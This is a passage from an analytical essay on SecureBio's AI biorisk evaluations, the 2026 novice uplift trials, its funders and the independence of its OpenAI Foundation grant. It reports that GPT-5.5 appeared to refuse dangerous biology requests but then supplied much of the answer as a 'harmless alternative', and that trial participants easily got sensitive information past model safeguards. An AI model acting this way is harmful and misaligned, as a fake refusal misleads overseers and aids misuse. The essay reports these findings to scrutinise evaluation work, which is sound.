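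These examples show that Open Philanthropy also funded sceptical work, but that work attracted little attention. 1a3orn could find no mention of the Oxford paper on LessWrong or the EA Forum, even though its conclusion would have been good news to people worried about AI and pandemics. This looks more like a habit of the community than something the funder planned. People who already believed in the danger cited the studies that supported it, and nobody involved had much reason to insist on a control group.

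The Centre's report also had a defence, since it said in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were too risky, and it defined "highly capable" models as ones that often match or beat humans across a broad range of tasks. 1a3orn accepted that the critique should have paid more attention to this. But the report also advised readers to assume that the next generation of models could be dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the footnote, where it declined to make any predictions about that generation.

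### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's next major contribution was a better test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025. Most earlier tests asked for textbook facts, which models had already mastered. VCT questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong or produced an ambiguous result, often with an image, and ask what to do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that answering them draws on tacit knowledge, which scientists pick up in "lab meetings and hallway conversations". The older objections to Esvelt's argument had also centred on tacit knowledge.

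Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and a test-taker must pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones to get it right. Guessing at random succeeds about once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a seven-statement question right only about 21% of the time. The virologists, who averaged about 22%, could therefore have judged most statements correctly. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

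OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities. Jasper Götting, who led the work at SecureBio, told Transformer (*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, 2026) that the result had shocked his team at first. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" because humans need years of practice to hold so many scattered details in mind, whereas a model does not.

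Newer models still compare well with the experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places its model among the highest scorers on the VCT's text-only questions, where experts averaged 21.1%. The comparison leaves out the questions with images, which make up 172 of the 279 in the version used. The report also cautions that the VCT measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

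The VCT addresses part of the 2023 criticism. The virologists could search the internet and still scored below the model, so the answers cannot be easy to look up. But a test of models and experts provides little evidence of what a novice could do with a model's help.

Soon afterwards, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the wider problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025). They found that models quickly reach top scores on most public tests, but that the implications for real danger are uncertain and existing evaluations do not fully address the most sceptical positions. A sceptic can accept every VCT score and still argue that answering questions is different from doing laboratory work. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, Epoch AI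 nevertheless rated the VCT well above rival tests because it targets the practical knowledge that matters.

### The controlled trials of 2026

Two trials published in February 2026 included the missing group. SecureBio co-wrote one of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Novices worked on difficult biology problems on a computer, either with access to several leading AI models or with only the internet. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, switching between the two conditions. Another 47, who could program, mostly did one long coding task each.

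On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which put them ahead of the virologists. On a similar SecureBio test about human pathogens, AI raised their score from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Across all eight sets of tasks, Zhang and colleagues put the improvement at 4.16 times, which is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to a little over 17%. That is still a large effect, and it bears out the 2023 co-author's argument that a model can be more useful than a search engine.

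One exception supports the critics. On a long virology problem, novices without AI scored 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, which is no real difference. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the advantage of having AI. That explanation fits 1a3orn's view that much of a model's usefulness lies in finding and digesting published work quickly. But a mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task, so the result is weak evidence.

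The trial has other limits. The results on written questions came from only ten people, who knew when they had access to AI. Seven of the 19 authors worked at SecureBio, which also wrote several of the tests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards, but the body of the paper makes only the weaker claim that these participants gave no indication of difficulty.

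The other trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, working mainly at the nonprofit Active Site, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous answers, so refusals are unlikely to explain the result.

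Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

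This does not show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is evidence against a very large effect for novices using mid-2025 models. The researchers had picked those models partly because they did well on the VCT, so the trial also shows that test scores can greatly overstate practical results.

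Four SecureBio staff helped with the design and operations of this trial, though none were authors. Jeff Kaufman sat on the biosafety committee. Götting and Lennart Justen, a co-author of the 2023 open-weights paper, were two of the three people who decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. They made these decisions without knowing who had used AI. Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, funded the trial.

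### How much of the criticism still holds

Some of the people who left out a control group in 2023 have since met the demand for one. The laboratory trial also weakens the charge that this research would always produce the same result. SecureBio staff and a co-author of the disputed paper helped with the trial, and its main result was that AI made no significant difference. The researchers registered their plan in advance and published what they found.

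No one has yet met 1a3orn's second demand, for evidence that missing information is what holds attackers back. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and an inventory of materials, and never required them to join the steps into one project. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks to learn from, which makes it hard to say whether knowledge is the real barrier. Cai writes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that SecureBio has begun to check AI-written protocols in laboratories. Those checks should show whether the instructions work, but not whether an attacker could obtain the materials or avoid being caught.

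SecureBio is now more open about this gap. In a February 2026 review, Mueller and Donoughe wrote that how benchmark performance translates into real-world risk "remains an open question", and made it a priority for the year. They also noted that the leading AI companies cite SecureBio's tests in their safety documents and that the VCT came up throughout a congressional hearing. The complaint that policy goes further than the evidence supports still has some force, although the evidence is much better than a class exercise and SecureBio itself acknowledges the main weakness in that evidence.

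The claim about future models is also unresolved. Both trials used models from mid-2025, which their developers have since replaced, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Both trials also studied novices, so neither tested how much AI helps people who are already trained. Most of the experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled attackers, such as a disgruntled virologist using AI, which is closer to Esvelt's original argument about the 30,000 people who already have the training.

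## Larger grants and independence from AI companies, late 2024 to 2026

### Grants from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn

In November 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio, its largest listed grant to the organization. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* does not restrict the money to a particular project, so SecureBio could decide how to spend it. Open Philanthropy recommended three more grants by the end of March 2025. The largest of these, according to Open Philanthropy, was for the NAO to sequence more samples and develop its early warning methods. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* describes a much smaller grant for a study of how virologists do on the VCT as a group instead of alone.

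| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Research on risks from biotechnology, over three years | $1,420,937 |
| August 2023 | Pathogen early warning | $570,000 |
| November 2024 | General support, over three years | $4,000,000 |
| February 2025 | NAO sequencing and research | $3,430,000 |
| March 2025 | Group performance on the VCT | $37,000 |
| March 2025 | Public dashboard of AI models' biology scores | $18,550 |
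| **Total** | | **$9,476,487** |

The true total is higher. Mueller and Donoughe reported in February 2026 that SecureBio had secured a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but they didn't give the amount. Open Philanthropy also paid for the NAO's office space.

SecureBio took in $7.3 million in 2024 and spent $4.3 million, according to its tax filing for that year. If it counted all three years of the $4 million grant of November 2024 at the start, as is normal in American accounting, a single funder's grant made up about 55% of that revenue. Counting the grant this way would also help explain why revenue exceeded spending by so much.

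Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives mainly to projects on AI risk, is a smaller supporter. He makes grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where a panel of evaluators recommends how to divide his money. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $754,000 for SecureBio's general support and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, with SecureBio as the receiving charity. The SecureDNA money may pass through SecureBio's accounts, but SecureBio can't spend it as its own.

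### Appeals to the movement

In late 2024 the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO) asked readers of the EA Forum for donations. It had nine full-time staff and $2.2 million in hand, the amount it expected to spend in 2025. The appeal addressed a common worry among EA donors, that Open Philanthropy would give less if they gave more. The NAO expected no further general support from Open Philanthropy for at least a year, so it thought that gifts towards new staff would add to its budget. It was much less sure about gifts for collecting and sequencing samples, because it was about to ask Open Philanthropy for more money for that work. It chose not to raise funds for sampling and sequencing on the Forum unless a donor specifically wanted to pay for them.

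That judgment proved correct when the $3.43 million grant arrived a few months later and exceeded the NAO's planned budget for the year. But another reason given for the appeal was that a broader mix of donors would make the NAO more stable and more independent of Open Philanthropy, and the new grant did not broaden that mix. It is hard to tell how much individuals gave in response. SecureBio's tax records show about $256,000 from the charitable funds run by Vanguard and Fidelity, which pass on money from individual donors, but they don't show who those donors were or why they gave.

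The pilot system was still far too small. The NAO estimated that it would flag an obviously engineered virus, but probably not before most people had caught it. In December 2024 Kaufman, by then the NAO's co-leader, told a conference on chemical and biological defence that around $10 million a year could pay for a system that detects a novel pathogen before it has infected 1 in 1,000 people. He also posted the talk, *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens* (Kaufman, 2024), on the EA Forum.

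The estimate depends on how much of a virus ends up in sewage. If 1% of people caught COVID-19 in the past week, about one in ten million of the genetic fragments a sequencer reads would come from the virus, or about 100 in a billion reads. Influenza is 10 to 100 times rarer in sewage, so a billion reads would include only one to ten from influenza. With a tenth as many infections, there might be one read or none, and the NAO would need ten times as much sequencing to see the same signal. In 2024, a billion read pairs cost about $900. Nasal swabs contain far more of a respiratory virus, but staff could collect only about 30 an hour from passers-by.

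The EA Forum appeal provides a rough check on the figure. In it, the NAO estimated that wastewater sequencing costing $940,000 a year would typically detect a virus that sheds like influenza or SARS-CoV-2 before it had infected 1% to 3% of people. With ten times the money, the NAO should therefore be able to detect it at 0.1% to 0.3%, which is close to what Kaufman said. However, the appeal's percentages refer only to people whose sewage the NAO monitors. An outbreak that began elsewhere could have spread much further nationally by the time the NAO detected it. In addition, the NAO's main working method in 2024 looked for signs of genetic engineering, so detecting a new natural virus would have required other methods, some still at the research stage. Kaufman said there was still a lot of uncertainty.

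SecureBio kept recruiting through the same channels. For some time Kaufman had been telling software engineers who wanted to work on biosecurity that he had no jobs for them. In October 2025 he published *Software Engineering at SecureBio*, which announced two jobs that required no background in biology, and he shared it on the EA Forum and LessWrong. SecureBio's head of AI research, a virologist who previously worked on far-UVC, also mentors fellows at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS is part of AI safety rather than effective altruism as such, but the two share many people and funders, including Tallinn.

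### Companies and governments as customers

The NAO relied on grants, while the AI team was also gaining customers. Mueller and Donoughe reported that in 2025 the AI team tripled its staff, licensed its tests to several leading AI companies and assessed some of their models before release. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry body, gave the team several grants, including one for research on AI agents. Companies usually pay SecureBio to assess their models.

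Two governments also hired SecureBio. In August 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, hired it to help assess what AI can do in biology. Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* lists a contract ceiling of $3 million, of which the government had committed only $331,800 by late 2025.

In February 2026 SecureBio (2026) announced a three-year contract with the European Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI Act. SecureBio will supply existing tests such as the VCT, write new ones and measure how human experts do on them. It won the work as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The AI Office is plainly outside the EA movement, but SecureBio's partners are less clearly outside it, since FAR.AI and two other members, SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were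 on Tallinn's 2025 list alongside SecureBio.

SecureBio also gives technical advice to an international working group on biological evaluations, with members from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which convenes the group with the Chinese organization Concordia AI, cautions that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk (NTI, 2026).

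### The OpenAI Foundation grant

In August 2026 SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. The grant is nearly twice the total in the table above. All of it goes to SecureBio Detection, which was called the NAO until early 2026.

The grant grew out of a conversation in May 2025 between Kaufman and Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI and was thinking about how to prepare for models that could help attackers cause pandemics. Kaufman recalled in *Thoughts on Taking OpenAI Foundation Funding* that his colleagues' main response was "maybe start with not making models that can do that?" He thought this was fair in many ways, but that other companies were moving just as fast, so the world would need better defences whatever OpenAI did. Shavit introduced him to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder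 of OpenAI. Shavit and Zaremba later moved to the foundation, where the talks continued.

SecureBio's main aim is to produce results faster. It took fourteen days to get from collecting a sample to a usable result, and it plans to cut this to three within a year. If infections double every three days, an outbreak grows almost thirteenfold in the eleven days saved. Most of the improvement should come from better transport, automated laboratory work and faster data processing rather than new science.

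SecureBio also plans to:

- sequence an average of 80 billion read pairs a week
- collect nasal swabs in three more cities
- check that it isn't systematically missing any class of virus
- pay outsiders to look for gaps that an attacker could exploit

The laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but had been running well below that because sequencing supplies were so expensive. At 2024 prices, the planned sequencing would cost about $3.7 million a year. SecureBio does not promise that the expanded system will catch a pathogen before it reaches 1 in 1,000 people, and it expects that protecting a whole country would cost much more.

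### Could the grant soften SecureBio's evaluations?

Kaufman's first worry was independence, because SecureBio's AI team evaluates OpenAI's models. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate body from the company, but its wealth is its stake in the company and the two boards are almost identical. Its staff include Anna Makanju, previously the company's vice-president of global impact. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they acknowledged concerns about conflicts of interest and the board's independence, the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The foundation could also give far more. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* values its stake at $180 billion, about ten thousand times this grant. The AI team might therefore hold back criticism of OpenAI to help Detection win the next grant.

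SecureBio's main safeguard is to keep the two divisions apart, with separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. The grant is held in its own account, which SecureBio may use only for Detection, and the grant's terms do not limit what anyone at SecureBio can publish. Detection staff do not review the AI team's evaluations before they are published. Kaufman wrote that Shavit had also insisted on the separation and had wanted to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough.

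The AI team also has a conflict of interest policy and has published its principles in SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment. In that document, the team promises never to accept funding that depends on its results and to disclose who paid for each assessment. Companies see reports before publication and can ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot remove unfavourable findings.

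These rules are sensible, but they do not fully separate the two divisions. Both belong to SecureBio, and in 2025 the AI team built a tool that helps Detection sort suspicious sequences. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has a stricter rule. It accepts payment for evaluations but refuses other grants from organizations whose models it evaluates. SecureBio could have taken this money under that rule only if the foundation counted as a separate organization from the company.

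Kaufman thought the best evidence of independence was SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The grant was then at its most sensitive stage, with encouraging signs but no decision, and the AI team's leaders knew about it. SecureBio had access to the model for about a week, with OpenAI's separate content filters switched off. The model outscored every human expert who had taken the VCT. On some tasks it appeared to refuse a dangerous request but then supplied much of the answer, presented as a harmless alternative. The AI team published these findings before the grant was decided. Kaufman later wrote that the safeguards were illusory on those benchmarks.

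The report is milder than his summary. It calls the model's refusals "relatively robust" overall and concludes that they probably limit how much help novices can get, but limit experts less. Its publication shows that the AI team was willing to release an awkward finding at a bad time. But one report cannot rule out what Kaufman called the real worry about independence, which is a gradual drift towards generosity without anyone asking for it.

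SecureBio's later *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is harder to interpret. The AI team found that OpenAI's next model refused only 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. This clear criticism comes near the end of the online summary, and neither the introduction nor the conclusion mentions it. The introduction instead says the analysis should help OpenAI "continue to deploy AI models that lessen the risk of biological misuse." The placement may have an innocent explanation, since SecureBio tested the safeguards only after the model's limited release. Still, Kaufman had asked readers to point out anything unfairly positive about OpenAI or Anthropic, and the introduction's sentence about OpenAI seems a reasonable candidate.

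Kaufman pointed out that the AI team has a closer financial tie to OpenAI than the grant. OpenAI itself paid for the GPT-5.5 evaluation, and no internal division separates the evaluators from that money. He considered access a bigger problem, because AI companies choose who may test their models and on what terms, and they may not invite back an evaluator who is too critical. His preferred solution was for governments to require companies to give evaluators access.

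### Could the grant weaken the pressure on AI companies?

Kaufman's second worry was that better defences would make AI companies feel safer and so less careful. He thought this effect was real but small, because the grant should help SecureBio notice an attack sooner but would not prevent the harm, and it covers only one kind of biological threat. He also argued that if this effect were a reason not to make the world safer, it would also be a reason to make the world more dangerous in order to alarm the companies, which he considered a terrible idea.

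He was more concerned that OpenAI might cite the grant as proof that it was acting responsibly, and so escape pressure to do something more costly and more useful. He asked readers to keep pressing the companies to slow down and, above all, to campaign for regulation.

A commenter on LessWrong was not persuaded and called OpenAI reckless, citing its handling of a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The commenter doubted that legal or reputational pressure would restrain OpenAI, and argued that SecureBio was giving it licence to keep advancing its models' biological abilities. The commenter also argued that inviting readers to hold SecureBio to account would not help, and that if Kaufman resigned in protest, someone with fewer scruples would replace him. More broadly, the commenter said that everyone in the AI race decides that their own contribution is justified at the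 margin, and that Kaufman was reasoning in the same way.

Kaufman agreed that OpenAI had been reckless and that existing pressures were too weak to stop it doing very dangerous work. But he argued that this counted against the objection, because if commercial competition already drives OpenAI forward as fast as it can go, accepting or refusing a grant for a pandemic monitoring project will hardly change its speed. This is a good answer to the claim about licence. It is less convincing on political cover, because Kaufman's largest concern had been that politicians and the public would put less pressure on OpenAI.

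Kaufman conceded one point to the commenter, who had said that a grant lasting several years would show more independence because SecureBio would not soon have to ask again. He replied that SecureBio had requested only one year of funding, and that this might have been a strategic mistake. It probably was, since a one-year grant means Detection will need OpenAI's goodwill again sooner.

The commenter also wanted every SecureBio report to open with a warning that AI development creates more risk than detection can prevent. Kaufman personally agreed with the warning but thought including it would lead people to dismiss the technical work. He said he gave more than half of his income to support that kind of advocacy.

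On Substack, Kaufman replied to a reader who worried that SecureBio would hold back criticism of AI companies. He said that criticizing those companies had never been Detection's job, but that the AI team has to report what it finds even when that damages a company. He also doubted that the grant did much for OpenAI's image, since many people still regard engineered pandemics as science fiction. He thought OpenAI would have gotten better publicity by funding free museum admission for local children.

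### What refusing the money would have cost

The LessWrong commenter also asked how much SecureBio had needed OpenAI's money. Kaufman estimated that turning down only OpenAI-linked funding would have delayed the work by about six months. If SecureBio had refused money linked to any AI company, fundraising would have been extremely hard. Detection would probably have had to shrink a lot or switch to work that other funders liked but it considered less valuable.

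He put Anthropic's employees in the wider category and thought Coefficient Giving probably belonged there too. The employees clearly fit, because many of them hold shares in Anthropic, whose models SecureBio evaluates. Coefficient Giving has a less direct link, since most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. By the same standard, Tallinn's grants also count, because he led Anthropic's first major funding round.

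If AI models are improving as quickly as SecureBio believes, a six-month delay is serious but not ruinous. The case for refusing only OpenAI's money is therefore stronger than Kaufman's overall conclusion suggests. Its weakness is that the replacement money would probably have come from people with a stake in Anthropic, whose models SecureBio also tests.
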